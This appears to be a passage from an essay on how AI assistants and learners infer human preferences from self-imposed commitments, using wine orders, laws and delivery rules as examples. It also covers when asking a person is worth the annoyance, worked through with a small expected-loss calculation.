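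Writing a law to teach an AI system isn't always manipulation. If a town's residents vote to limit their own late-night deliveries, partly so that delivery robots will learn that they value quiet, their vote may be unusually clear evidence of that value. The same may be true of the drinker who hands over a key while the assistant is watching. Unlike the nightclub chain, the residents and the drinker accept the restraint themselves.

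### When to ask

Much of this guesswork is unnecessary if the learner can ask. A question is worth asking when the answer could change what the learner does and the likely improvement is greater than the annoyance. Suppose ordering wine for someone who wants to stop does 10 units of harm, leaving it off the list for someone who is content does 3, and the annoyance of a question counts as 0.2.

After the key and the twenty nights, a learner that treats the nights as independent estimates a 0.3% chance that the drinker wants to stop. Ordering the wine then has an average loss of only 0.03, so the learner orders without asking. A learner that allows for habit estimates an 87% chance. Its best choice without asking is to leave the wine off the order, which has an average loss of 0.13 × 3 = 0.39, so it asks. Treating the nights as independent therefore leads to the wrong answer and makes the average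 loss look too small to justify asking.

Jeon and colleagues suggest choosing the question that the learner expects to be most informative, taking the person's time into account. In their tests, asking for demonstrations first and comparisons later, to settle the details, worked best. But Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative from the start when people choose unreliably. For the drinker, that favors asking whether they would rather have wine every night of the week or only on Saturday, instead of watching what they do.

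How people choose to communicate is also evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it or talk to it. If the drinker could have blocked wine in the assistant's settings with one tap, but gave a friend the key instead, the drinker may have wanted a restraint they couldn't undo at nine in the evening. Before inferring this, the learner would have to check that the drinker knew about the setting.

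An answer given at nine mostly shows what the drinker wants at nine, so the assistant should ask on Sunday morning whether, when the drinker requests wine on a weekday evening, it should place the order, mention the key first, or wait until the next day. It could ask again a month later, when the drinker has seen how the arrangement works. The drinker's answer is itself a small commitment, so the same conditions apply to it, but the assistant at least knows exactly which options the drinker had.

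Sometimes the person is the wrong one to ask, or can't answer. If the woman with anorexia wants help with the lock, the assistant should consult her doctors. An assistant that asks about everything will also get careless answers, or none. When the evidence is a law, the learner should ask the people it restrains what they want for themselves and, separately, what they want for everyone. Ben, who stays at the bar only because his colleagues do, would answer the two questions differently. The learner can't question the voters who ratified a constitution a century ago, but it can ask people now living under it whether they would adopt it again.
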